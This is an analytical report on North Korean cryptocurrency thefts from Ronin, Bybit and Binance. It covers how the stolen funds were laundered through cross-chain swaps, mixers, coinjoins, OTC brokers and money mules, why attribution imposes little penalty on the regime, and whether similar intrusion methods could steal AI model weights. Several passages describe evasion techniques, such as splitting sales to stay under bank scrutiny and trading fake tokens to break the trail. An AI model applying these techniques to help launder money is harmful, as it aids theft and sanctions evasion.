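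Moving stolen money to another blockchain creates more work for investigators. If a launderer exchanges ether for bitcoin, the trail stops on one ledger and resumes on another, so investigators have to match the deposit with the payout. The launderers converted 86.29% of the ether stolen from Bybit to bitcoin within a month of the theft, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*. ZeroShadow found that 95% of the Bybit money passed through decentralised services.

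One of these services is THORChain, a network of computers that swaps coins between blockchains without checking customers' identities. On 31 October 2026 the FBI asked its operators and others to block the Binance thieves' addresses. More than $600 million of the Binance money had still passed through THORChain by late November, according to estimates by Chainalysis and Elliptic in AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026). Elliptic warned that this figure might count some coins more than once.

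TRM estimated that THORChain earned at most $1 million in fees from these swaps, less than 0.2% of the $600 million, so moving money between blockchains takes little out of the proceeds. Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, argues that 98% of its trading serves people's financial freedom and that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. They probably would, but few services can exchange hundreds of millions of dollars in ether for bitcoin without asking questions. Closing THORChain would therefore probably slow the launderers down or give them a worse price.

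*Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Elliptic, the launderers also tried to break the trail by creating worthless tokens and trading them against stolen coins in the pools of decentralised exchanges. The stolen coins then reach a new wallet without a direct payment from the old one. Elliptic had seen a similar technique after the Bybit theft, so investigators already knew to look for it.

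### Mixing

A mixer combines many customers' coins so that outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. Tornado Cash, which the Ronin thieves used, does this on Ethereum. Customers deposit standard amounts of ether and later withdraw the same amounts to new addresses, proving cryptographically that they made a deposit without revealing which one. On Bitcoin, a coinjoin puts several people's coins into a single transaction with many recipients.

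Both methods work better when many other people are using them. A thief with hundreds of millions of dollars may supply much of the pool, and investigators can then look for withdrawals that match the thief's deposits in size and timing. The pattern of deposits can also help identify the thief. In June 2022 hackers stole $100 million from another bridge, Harmony, and sent about 41% of it to Tornado Cash within days. Elliptic blamed Lazarus partly because the automated deposits resembled those made with the Ronin money, according to Ligon (2022), in *North Korean hackers were behind the $100 million Harmony crypto heist*.

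Elliptic estimates that $342 million of the Binance money had gone through a coinjoin service by late November 2026. Someone using the pseudonym Kruw coordinates most of that service. The $342 million is less than a tenth of the money that escaped freezing. Some of the same coins may also appear in the THORChain figure, so adding the two figures could count those coins twice. Elliptic says the launderers will still need a broker or a similar service to get cash.

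### Selling to brokers

38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) reports that North Korean hackers usually convert their coins to USDT, a stablecoin issued by Tether, and send it to an over-the-counter broker, most often in China. These brokers trade privately with customers instead of matching them on a public exchange. The hackers get rid of stablecoins at the start of the laundering process but buy them back at the end, presumably because brokers want something with a steady dollar value. This gives issuers a second chance to freeze the money. In July 2024, Tether froze coins in a wallet belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group, after the wallet had reportedly received about $35 million from the DMM Bitcoin theft.

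The brokers buy the coins at a discount and pay in yuan, in goods or through informal cash networks. Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, says that TraderTraitor's launderers pay the group either a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers have already paid a lump sum when the coins are frozen, they bear the loss, although they may demand a bigger discount next time. If they owe a percentage of what they sell, North Korea shares the loss.

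Outsiders have to guess when the handover happens. The blockchain doesn't show when someone sells the key to an address, and a payment from a hacker to a broker looks like any other. Elliptic believes ownership often changes on the Bitcoin blockchain, because patterns of behaviour shift there. Other investigators infer a handover when stolen coins are mixed with the proceeds of investment scams, or when exchanges see customers using different devices. Owen and També acknowledge that the overlap between the networks makes it hard to tell North Korea's habits from its helpers'. The quick handover that Barnhart describes may therefore fit some operations better than others. A day after the Binance theft, TRM still treated $2.4 billion as the attacker's.

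Converting the coins to cash takes many small sales. An exchange employee told Owen and També that North Koreans sell stablecoins to individuals in lots of about $7,000, which may fall below the level at which banks investigate. Accounts often belong to money mules, who are paid to let someone else use their identity. Many are Indonesian, Filipino or Chinese. Some brokers' offices keep cash on hand, so a courier can collect banknotes without a bank transfer.

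The launderers can be surprisingly open. When one exchange holds a suspicious transaction, they may send its customer service 50 to 70 messages demanding a refund. Others have complained on Telegram about frozen money and cited transactions from the Bybit theft.

Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of a North Korean bank, worked with brokers in China and Hong Kong who converted stolen coins to dollars through exchanges and shell companies, according to court documents described in Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers*. Hong Kong front companies then used the dollars to buy goods for North Korea. In April 2023, US prosecutors charged Sim with conspiring with two of the brokers, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man. 38 North notes that both brokers were reportedly still converting stolen coins that October, six months after the charges named them.

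The MSMT's other examples include Russian brokers who cashed out at least $60 million and a partner in Hong Kong who helped convert more than $100 million linked to Bybit, according to DL News. The US Treasury accuses Huione of receiving at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts. These cases add up to about $200 million of the billions stolen, so most of the cashing out remains undocumented.

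Large exchanges, including the one that North Korea later robbed, have also handled some of the money. ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, found that Binance deposit accounts received $900 million in one year from a platform that North Korean hackers were using for laundering. It is unclear how much of that sum came from thefts.

North Korea can sometimes avoid brokers. In 2024 officials from its main missile exporter contracted to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT, and a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in USDT. When a seller accepts USDT, North Korea avoids the broker's discount, but Tether can still freeze the payment if it identifies the address.

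### What became of the Ronin and Bybit money

The US Treasury sanctioned the address that held most of the ether stolen from Ronin. This barred Americans from dealing with the address and warned exchanges in other countries, but the thieves could still move the coins. In August 2022 the Treasury also sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, which it said had laundered more than $455 million from the theft. It lifted those sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers.

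Chainalysis announced in September 2022 that investigators had seized about $30 million of the Ronin money, roughly a tenth of the total after adjusting for the fall in ether's price. The $46 million that the Axie DAO was still waiting for in July 2025 may be largely the same coins at a higher price. 38 North reports that a representative of a North Korean arms-trading company controlled accounts in Cambodia that held part of the proceeds of a March 2022 Lazarus theft. It does not name the victim, but the date fits Ronin, so some of the remaining money may have gone there.

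Bybit lost only ether and tokens closely tied to it, so the thieves had no large stock of stablecoins for issuers to freeze. On 21 April 2025 Ben Zhou said that 68.57% of the stolen money was still traceable, 27.59% had "gone dark" and 3.84% was frozen. The frozen part had been worth about $58 million on the day of the theft. Investigators knew where the traceable coins were, but the coins were not necessarily recoverable.

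The launderers kept moving the traceable coins, and ZeroShadow reported in July 2025 that they had processed $1 billion in four months. By September, according to the MSMT, they had converted all of the Bybit money to cash. That cannot be literally true if the coins Zhou counted as frozen stayed frozen, and the claim rests on information from an unnamed government that has published no evidence for it. "Nearly all" is safer, but even then, seven months of public tracing, with thousands of known addresses, would have recovered very little.

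| Theft | Frozen or seized | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ronin | about $30 million seized by September 2022 | much of it went through Tornado Cash |
| Bybit | 3.84%, about $58 million, frozen by April 2025 | nearly all cashed out by September 2025 |
| Binance | about $2.7 billion, or 43%, frozen within a day | laundering continued in late November 2026 |

A much higher share of the stolen funds was frozen in the Binance case, in large part because of the kind of coins stolen. The thieves took $1.6 billion in USDT from one Binance wallet alone. Faster cooperation between companies and police helped, but it would have saved far less if Binance's hot wallets had held only ether and bitcoin.

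### Frozen, seized and returned at Binance

Announcements about the Binance money often use "recovered" for coins that have been frozen, seized or returned. Frozen coins cannot move but are still at the thieves' addresses. Seized coins are under a government's control by court order, and returned coins are back with Binance. Before seized coins are returned, the government usually asks a judge to order forfeiture, which ends the thieves' claim to the coins, and the judge decides who has a right to them.

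| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | nearly $2.7 billion | frozen, according to TRM |
| 30 October | $2.4 billion | held by the attacker in assets with no issuer, according to TRM |
| 12 November | over $1.2 billion | part of the frozen sum that a court let the US seize or restrain |
| 23 November | over $1.1 billion | what the US asked a court to forfeit |
| 2 December | $27.8 million | returned to Binance |

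Most of these amounts overlap. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the $1.2 billion is part of the $2.7 billion. The word "seized" in its headline may overstate what had happened by then, because the court order allowed the government to "seize or restrain" the coins. The US Department of Justice describes the assets in its forfeiture case as already restrained, so the $1.1 billion falls largely or wholly within the $1.2 billion.

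The $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer is the only separate amount. It happens to match an early count of frozen coins in White (2026), *It's always North Korea*, but these assets cannot be frozen. TRM's frozen and unfreezable sums total $5.1 billion, about $1.3 billion less than the $6.36 billion it says was stolen. The thieves may already have passed on some of the difference, and some may be in minor tokens that lost value when they tried to sell.

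Later totals for frozen coins are slightly higher. On 23 November, the Justice Department said it had helped with the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of more than $2.9 billion. AsiaOne put the amount frozen by issuers at about $2.85 billion on 27 November. The Justice Department's total combines all three outcomes, so it doesn't show how much Binance has recovered.

By early December, less than half a percent of the stolen amount had been returned. The first return, on 2 December, was 27.8 million units of the stablecoin USD1, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). BitGo, which issues USD1, could move frozen coins without the holder's consent and transferred them to Binance. Other issuers with that power could return much more once they are satisfied about who owns it. A court in Abu Dhabi has also granted Binance an order freezing stolen assets.

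### How much North Korea might keep

A simple formula gives an estimate of what a theft earns:

proceeds = amount stolen × share not frozen × share left after brokers' discounts

In the Binance heist, the attacker stole $6.3 billion, and about 57% of it, or $3.6 billion, escaped the early freezes. The discounts in the table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range. The last column applies them only to the $2.4 billion that TRM could still identify as held by the attacker, in case the missing $1.3 billion is worth nothing to North Korea.

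| Assumed discount | Proceeds from $3.6 billion | Proceeds from $2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 25% | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

On the main estimate, North Korea would earn more than the total stolen from Bybit even if brokers took half. The total stolen from Binance was about a sixth of the country's estimated annual output, so proceeds of $1.8 billion to $3.2 billion would be roughly 5% to 9% of that output. Ari Redbord of TRM told Reuters that the thieves "don't have to get a lot off" to make the theft worthwhile.

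The freezes probably cost North Korea far more than the brokers will. Brokers would need a 75% discount to take another $2.7 billion out of the remaining $3.6 billion.

Earlier thefts offer a rough check. Security researcher Tay Monahan estimated that North Korea had laundered up to $1.5 billion of about $1.8 billion stolen from Bybit and other exchanges, despite freezes and fees, according to CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion*. That is up to 83%, compared with 51% for Binance at the lowest assumed discount. The lower share for Binance makes sense because so much of the money was in coins that issuers could freeze. But Monahan estimated the amount laundered, which may be more than the cash the thieves received.

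The formula leaves out further freezes and changes in the price of the coins. Both could matter, because selling this much takes a long time. At the pace ZeroShadow found after the Bybit theft, $1 billion every four months, laundering $3.6 billion would take more than a year. Redbord expects it to take months or years. North Korea can also wait. In 2022, a tracing company found that the country still held $170 million in unlaundered coins, some stolen as early as 2017.

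### Known addresses cost more than a known culprit

Issuers had frozen nearly $2.7 billion at Binance by 30 October, the day before the FBI officially accused TraderTraitor. The issuers needed only the addresses, so they could have frozen the same coins even if nobody had ever identified the thieves.

Attribution made it harder to sell the rest of the stolen cryptocurrency, because exchanges that take North Korean money risk penalties under sanctions law. But a service such as THORChain can ignore the FBI's list of addresses, and brokers can use mules whose accounts look unconnected to those addresses.

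The thieves therefore gain more from speed than from anonymity, at least in the first hours. Hiding their identity would not have saved their stablecoins at Binance, but swapping them sooner might have. Once they hold ether or bitcoin at addresses they control, they can wait, as they did after the Ronin theft. They need to hurry again when they convert the coins back to USDT or send them to an exchange that cooperates with the police. By then they also need to disguise where the coins came from, because buyers care more about that than about whether the thieves have been publicly named.

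## Why exposure costs the regime so little

An accusation harms a state only if someone acts on it. After the four thefts, governments charged or sanctioned hackers and their helpers, published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and issued joint statements. These measures hindered laundering but took away little that the North Korean state still had.

### What followed each accusation

US prosecutors appear to have publicly charged alleged hackers in only one of the four thefts, the one from Bangladesh Bank. The charges against Park Jin Hyok became public in September 2018, and the US Treasury sanctioned him and his employer, Chosun Expo, the same day. A wider indictment, made public in February 2021, added two more programmers, Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il, and accused the three of conspiring to steal and extort more than $1.3 billion from banks and other companies. None of them has appeared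 in an American court.

After the Ronin theft, the Treasury concentrated on the laundering. In April 2022 it sanctioned the address that held the stolen ether. In May it sanctioned Blender, the first mixer it had sanctioned, and in August it sanctioned another, Tornado Cash. But Tornado Cash is a program on Ethereum, and the Treasury cannot stop it from running.

The Treasury's main step after the Bybit theft came in November 2025, when it sanctioned bankers and others who had laundered North Korean money. By then the hackers had cashed out nearly everything they took from Bybit, so the sanctions could affect only later thefts.

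| Theft | Charges against alleged hackers | Sanctions that followed | Diplomatic response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | one person in 2018, two more in 2021 | Park and Chosun Expo in 2018, three hacking groups in 2019 | no UN resolution on the theft |
| Ronin | none known | one address and two mixers in 2022 | proposed UN asset freeze on Lazarus, never adopted |
| Bybit | none known | bankers and other launderers in November 2025 | MSMT report and joint statement in late 2025 |
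| Binance | none known by early December | none known by early December | US calls for enforcement, and an offer to talk |

The United States proposed the UN asset freeze in April 2022, weeks after the Ronin theft, in a draft resolution that was mainly a response to missile tests. China and Russia vetoed the resolution in May. Even a successful vote would have added little, because the RGB was already under a UN asset freeze.

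The joint statement after the Bybit heist accompanied the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's report on North Korean hackers and IT workers (German Federal Foreign Office, *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, 2025). North Korea's UN mission called the report's hacking claims "a fabricated story based on imagination" (Kim, *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*, 2026).

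The report did not visibly slow the thefts. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* gives the team's count of $1.65 billion stolen from January to September 2025, including $1.4 billion from Bybit. That leaves $250 million from all other thefts in those nine months. In the three months after the report came out, the hackers stole another $400 million, according to the State Department statement in Global Sanctions. One or two large thefts could account for the increase, so it doesn't show that the report led to more theft.

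### Russia's veto of the UN panel

For about 15 years a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and reported to the Security Council. Its findings had authority because China and Russia had both agreed to create the panel, but it could not punish anyone.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia ended the panel on 28 March 2024 by vetoing a US draft that would have extended its mandate until 30 April 2025. Lederer (2024) reports that thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia had repeatedly agreed to earlier renewals. The sanctions themselves stayed in force.

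Western governments thought Russia was protecting its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. In a joint statement, five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into breaches by North Korea "and by Russia itself" (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024). The US ambassador to the UN said in Seoul in April 2024 that Washington was looking for another way to monitor the sanctions (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). Eleven governments set up the MSMT in October 2024.

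The new team can publish without Russia's consent, and its 2025 report on hacking is unusually detailed. But because its only members are the United States and friendly countries, a bank or official in China can dismiss its findings as one side's opinion more easily than those of a UN report. North Korea's UN mission already makes this argument, saying that the team was "recklessly formed" outside the UN and that the international community could not recognise it. Outsiders have learned more about the hackers since 2024, but the findings have less authority in China and Russia, where many of the launderers work.

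### The response to the Binance theft

Several measures that look like responses to the Binance theft came before it. For example, the Treasury announced its sanctions over North Korean IT workers on 28 October 2026, the day before the theft. The theft was not retaliation for the sanctions either, because the hackers had been moving through Binance's systems since 20 October.

The amounts in the October sanctions were also small compared with what the hackers took from Binance the next day. According to 蕃新聞's *美財政部制裁10人1實體 打擊北韓IT工作者詐騙 俄籍中介涉加密兌換550萬美元* (2026), a Taiwanese report, two Russian brokers on the list had together converted about $5.5 million in cryptocurrency, less than a thousandth of the amount taken from Binance.

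Also on 28 October, the MSMT's members and the European Union issued a joint statement welcoming recent American, Australian and European sanctions and urging all UN members, especially the permanent members of the Security Council, to carry out the existing resolutions in full, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026). North Korea's foreign ministry replied on 31 October that "futile" sanctions would never work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). The theft had happened two days before this reply, but the ministry was answering the 28 October statement.

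| Date in 2026 | Event | Response to the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | South Korea's foreign minister proposes new sanctions | no |
| 28 October | US sanctions and the joint statement | no |
| 31 October | the FBI names TraderTraitor and lists addresses to block | yes |
| 31 October | Trump says the US would talk to North Korea | yes |
| 7 November | the State Department calls for enforcement | yes |
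| 12 and 23 November | US court order and forfeiture case | yes |

President Trump's first public reaction, on the day of the FBI's accusation, was "I'm not concerned," according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026). He added that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to North Korea about it." Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that Trump was still open to talks with Kim Jong Un, though they had no meeting scheduled.

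Trump had wanted to restart talks for some time, and Pyongyang had shown little interest in discussing its nuclear programme, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026). So an offer to talk was hardly a penalty. Trump may have made harsher threats in private, but none has become public.

The State Department took a firmer line a week later. A spokesperson told the news agency Yonhap that all UN members should enforce existing sanctions and called coordinated unilateral sanctions "a strong tool". The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports that the department did not directly say whether it had discussed new sanctions with Seoul.

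South Korea was already divided over sanctions before the theft. On 1 October Foreign Minister Cho Hyun proposed additional unilateral sanctions at a meeting of the National Security Council's standing committee, according to Jung (2026) in *Policy rift emerges within Seoul over N. Korea sanctions*. He was responding to a land mine that had wounded three South Korean soldiers in the Demilitarized Zone on 21 September. Kim (2026) reported in *Unification minister opposed North Korea cyber sanctions over mine incident* that Unification Minister Chung Dong-young objected that sanctions on hackers had nothing to do with a mine.

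The Binance theft removed that objection, but the ministries still disagreed. On 5 November a unification ministry official said the government did not yet know enough about the theft to begin discussing a response (The Korea Herald, *No talks yet on sanctions over N. Korea's alleged Binance theft*, 2026). The foreign ministry said it was reviewing possible cyber sanctions. A senior diplomat called the security implications of recent crypto thefts "significant" (The Korea Herald, *Senior Seoul diplomat says crypto heists carry 'significant' intl. security implications*, 2026). Chung's side of the government wants to keep talks with Pyongyang possible, and new sanctions might rule them out.

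Press reports up to 2 December, only five weeks after the theft, mention no new sanctions on North Korea over it from Washington, Seoul or anyone else. The Treasury may still act, since it took more than eight months after the Bybit theft to sanction the bankers.

### A theft as a calculation

The effect of being named can be written as an inequality. A state that cared only about money would go ahead with a theft if:

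expected proceeds > operating cost + (chance of being named × marginal penalty)

The expected proceeds are the chance the theft succeeds multiplied by the money the state would keep after freezes and brokers' discounts. The operating cost includes salaries, equipment and false identities. The marginal penalty is the harm other countries would do to the state for this theft, beyond what they already do. The approach comes from the economics of crime, in particular Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

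Suppose a hacking unit has a 10% chance of a theft that would leave the state with $2 billion, and the operation costs $20 million whether or not it succeeds. The expected proceeds are $200 million. The $2 billion is within the range estimated for Binance, and the other figures are invented. The table compares a state that would suffer an extra $5 million in penalties with one that has a large export trade and would lose $5 billion.

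| Chance of being named | Total cost with a $5 million penalty | Total cost with a $5 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $20.5 million | $520 million |
| 50% | $22.5 million | $2.52 billion |
| 100% | $25 million | $5.02 billion |

The exporting state would give up the theft once its chance of being named rose above 3.6%, so it would have a strong reason to hide its identity. The other state would go ahead even if it were certain to be named, because certainty adds only $5 million to its costs. A penalty would have to reach $180 million to change its decision.

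The US government now names the culprit within days, but this may have had little effect on North Korea because the chance of being named for a very large theft was already high. Raising it further achieves nothing if the penalty is close to zero. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that large cyberattacks should be easier to deter than small ones, because their victims have more reason to find the culprit and retaliate. Investigators have tried harder after North Korea's largest thefts, but governments have not retaliated in proportion.

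Sanctions on North Korea are very harsh, but the additional penalty for theft is small. The UN imposed the sanctions over nuclear and missile tests, so North Korea would lose a lot of trade even if it didn't rob exchanges. George Stigler described the general problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). If the law punishes a small theft as severely as a large one, a thief may as well commit the large one. Governments have already used most of their economic penalties on the weapons programme and have few left to punish theft.

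### How much North Korea has to lose

The claim that the marginal penalty is near zero rests on several premises, and some of them are weaker than they sound.

By 2022, sanctions on North Korea were already close to total on paper, but enforcement is much less complete. A country could punish a theft without passing any new rule, by inspecting more ships, sending North Korean workers home or closing brokers' accounts. Only China could impose the harshest enforcement, because most of North Korea's legal trade crosses the Chinese border.

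North Korea trades little with the countries that accuse it. The United States, for example, buys no North Korean goods, so it has no imports to cut off. North Korea does still have foreign trade to lose. It depends heavily on China for goods and earns a great deal from arms sales to Russia, and losing either would hurt.

The regime can also pass much of the harm from sanctions on to ordinary people, as Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland argue in *Hard Target* (2017), their study of sanctions and inducements applied to North Korea. Officials can reserve scarce fuel and foreign currency for the army and the elite, and citizens cannot vote them out. A penalty that costs the country $180 million may therefore feel much smaller to the people who decide whether to steal.

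Protection by China and Russia is a stronger premise, but that protection is recent. Both countries voted for the UN sanctions resolutions of 2016 and 2017, and the vetoes came only in 2022 and 2024. Russia's interest in North Korean weapons grew with the war in Ukraine, and in June 2024 the two countries signed a treaty that promises military help if either is attacked. The regime could not have counted on this much support at the time of the Bangladesh Bank theft. It could by the time of the Binance theft, though Russia might lose interest once it needs fewer shells.

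North Korea's nuclear weapons probably matter less here than people often assume. They make an invasion or an air strike extremely dangerous, but governments rarely go to war over stolen money, even against a country without them. The weapons may do more to deter intermediate steps, such as stopping North Korean ships by force, because a clash at sea could escalate. They offer little protection against sabotage of the hackers' computers. North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours in December 2014, days after the United States promised to respond to the Sony attack, although Washington never claimed responsibility.

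The hackers are out of reach of American courts, even though they aren't all in Pyongyang. Park had worked in the Chinese city of Dalian, according to the affidavit by Shields, and the Treasury's October 2026 list includes the heads of two groups of North Korean IT workers in Russia. Police in either country could arrest such people, but for political reasons neither government is likely to hand them to the United States.

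### Which costs are real

Seizures are the most obvious objection to calling the thefts nearly costless, but an unknown thief would have lost most of the same money. The US Department of Justice is asking a court to forfeit part of the frozen Binance money, and *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026) describes federal agents using court orders to chip away at North Korea's cyberattacks. Freezing is a risk of stealing any coin that has an issuer, so the inequality treats frozen coins as a reduction in expected proceeds. Adding them to the marginal penalty as well would count them twice.

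Attribution can reduce the proceeds because brokers who buy coins from North Korea risk sanctions, so they may ask for a bigger discount than they would from another thief. On the $3.6 billion that escaped the early freezes at Binance, each extra ten percentage points of discount would cost the regime $360 million. That is more than the $180 million needed to stop the theft in the worked example, so this could be the largest cost of being named. However, brokers would want a large discount on coins from the most famous theft in the industry's history, whoever stole them, and nobody has published a comparison of what they charge different thieves. Even with an extra ten-point discount, the Binance theft would have paid very well.

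Victims also improve their defences. Binance tightened its wallet controls, and other exchanges have presumably reviewed their own. This makes the next attack less likely to succeed and, unlike a sanction, works even against a thief with nothing left to lose. Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) lists four ways to discourage an attacker: the threat of punishment, defence, economic ties that an attack would damage, and norms. North Korea has few economic ties with the countries it robs and seems to care little about their norms, so defence looks the most promising. But exchanges would have improved their defences after any theft this large, and attribution only helps them know which tricks to expect.

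Helpers abroad risk prison, as the case of the RCBC branch manager in Manila shows. In 2021 an American court sentenced Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who had laundered money for North Korean hackers, to more than 11 years. The same year, Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States on money laundering charges. His case concerned luxury goods rather than hacking, but North Korea cut off diplomatic relations with Malaysia within days.

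The regime evidently dislikes losing its people abroad, so this hurts it, but others bear most of the harm. Foreign brokers risk prison in return for a share of the money, and North Korea can look for new ones when the police catch the old. Charges alone reportedly did not stop two of its brokers, and police would have to arrest many at once before discounts rose sharply.

The regime also has a reputation to protect. In her denial, Kim Yo Jong complained that the United States was damaging her country's international image, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). The harm may be greatest with countries that have not taken sides, which might otherwise trade with North Korea or invite its officials. But the regime has had a reputation for cyber theft since at least 2018 and has kept stealing. If it cares about its reputation, it must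 care more about the money than about the damage from one more accusation.

### The penalties nobody has used

The hardest objection to answer is that governments have not tried their most painful options. In September 2005, the US Treasury called Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean customers. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and other banks, afraid of similar treatment, stopped dealing with North Koreans. Pyongyang refused to make progress in nuclear talks until it got the money back in 2007. The sum was tiny next to the Binance theft, but the regime valued access to banks far more than the money.

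Washington could threaten larger Chinese banks in the same way. It has used this power sparingly, as against the regional Bank of Dandong in 2017. Cutting a major bank off from dollars would cause serious problems for China and for American companies that trade there, and Beijing could retaliate. The threat would also work less well than in 2005, because brokers now pay North Korea partly in stablecoins, goods and cash. But banks still matter because somebody has to turn large sums into yuan.

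So the marginal penalty is low because governments seldom impose the penalties they have, and the regime can see this. A more careful version of the inequality would multiply the harm from each penalty by the chance that governments impose it. Suppose that measures against Chinese banks would cost North Korea $2 billion, and that the regime sees a 1% chance of them after a theft. The expected penalty is $20 million, too little to stop the theft in the worked example. At 9%, it would reach the necessary $180 million. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate how much deterrence depends on whether the regime believes the threat.

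Washington could also relax some sanctions and promise to restore them after the next theft, so that North Korea would again have something to lose by being named. The relief would have to be worth more than hacking, which brought in over $2 billion in 2025 before laundering costs. The regime would also have to believe that ending the thefts would keep the sanctions off, which is doubtful given its weapons programme.

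Being named for a theft therefore does North Korea little harm. The visible harm includes larger discounts, lost helpers and some embarrassment, which together probably come to much less than the proceeds of one large theft. The case is strongest for the period since 2022, by which time Russia and China had begun to block new sanctions.

### Other reasons to keep stealing

North Korea might keep stealing even if being named carried a heavy penalty, because it badly needs foreign money. That need makes each stolen dollar more valuable to the regime without changing the penalty.

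Need probably explains why North Korea began stealing on a large scale, but it explains the recent thefts less well. The MSMT estimates that the country's foreign income had recovered by 2024, helped by arms sales to Russia. If need were the main reason, thefts should have fallen as that income grew. Instead, they rose in 2025 and again in 2026, though a single theft accounts for most of each year's total. A regime with expensive weapons to build may also never feel that it has enough money.

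Internal quotas are another possible explanation. The hackers have orders to raise revenue, and 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) places the country's IT workers inside a bureaucracy of organisations that raise money for the state and are under UN sanctions. A hacker with a quota to meet may fear a superior in Pyongyang much more than a US statement attributing the theft to North Korea. In that case, the inequality doesn't describe how victims are chosen, because the person choosing them never weighs the harm to the state.

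This explanation fits the many smaller thefts well, because they look like steady work towards a target, but it fits the largest thefts less well. If Kim Jong Un does communicate directly with the units about significant operations, as one MSMT government thinks, then he, who is responsible for the whole state, either approved the Binance theft or let it go ahead.

These explanations can all be true. Leaders who need money can set high targets because they expect little punishment. But the explanations have different implications for other governments. If need matters most, cutting off the arms trade with Russia could lead to more hacking. If quotas matter most, a penalty will work only if it is large enough to make the leadership change the targets. If thefts fell after a sharp new penalty while the regime's other income stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the thefts continue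 because being named brings so little punishment. Governments have not yet imposed a large enough penalty over a theft to test this.

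## Whether the same methods could take AI model weights

North Korea loses so little by being blamed for thefts that it might also try to steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its hackers copied company data in the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. But stealing weights would resemble stealing cryptocurrency only in the early stages.

| Stage | Cryptocurrency theft | Theft of weights |
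|---|---|---|
| Getting in | through an engineer, a supplier or a developer tool | the same |
| Access needed | a system that can approve a transfer | a system that can read the whole file |
| Taking it | a few signed messages | copying a very large file |
| What the victim can notice | missing money | unusual traffic, but nothing missing |
| Undoing it | issuers can freeze some coins | nobody can recall a finished copy |

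### Getting in

Hackers reached the wallets of Bybit and Binance through software engineers, and probably got into Sky Mavis the same way. AI companies employ similar engineers, who download much of the same free software and use the same recruitment sites.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to attack an AI company to get its weights. Several match methods used in the heists, such as deceiving employees, using one stolen login to reach further systems, and breaking in through a supplier. The list also includes getting an agent hired. Attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations, though not necessarily AI companies.

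### North Korean approaches to AI companies

No North Korean attempt to steal model weights appears to have become public by early December 2026. There is public evidence that North Koreans have sought jobs at AI companies and that malicious code linked to North Korean hackers has run at one of the largest.

The job seekers are mostly IT workers using false identities to earn wages for the regime. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, tracked more than 130 such identities for the login-security company Okta and linked them to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. Interviews at AI companies, including businesses that only add AI to existing products, rose markedly from mid-2023. Conant and Tilley think this was probably because AI companies were hiring quickly and the workers applied wherever there were vacancies. At most 10%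 of the candidates in their sample got a further interview.

Amazon, which develops AI models and rents out computing power, has counted nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Koreans to get jobs there, according to *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The count has roughly doubled in a year, though part of the rise may reflect better detection. Most jobs at Amazon give no access to model weights.

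Some IT workers have taken data as well as wages. The US Justice Department described a scheme in which an overseas worker accessed the systems of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The intrusion lasted from January to April 2024 and exposed military technical data under US export controls. The department has also accused North Korean IT workers of copying proprietary data from employers and extorting those companies. A worker hired under a false name can therefore reach sensitive files, but the published facts of the contractor's case do not include any access to model weights.

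The malicious code reached OpenAI on 31 March 2026, when an automated process downloaded and ran a tampered version of Axios, a free library that programs use to communicate over the web, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed its intellectual property.

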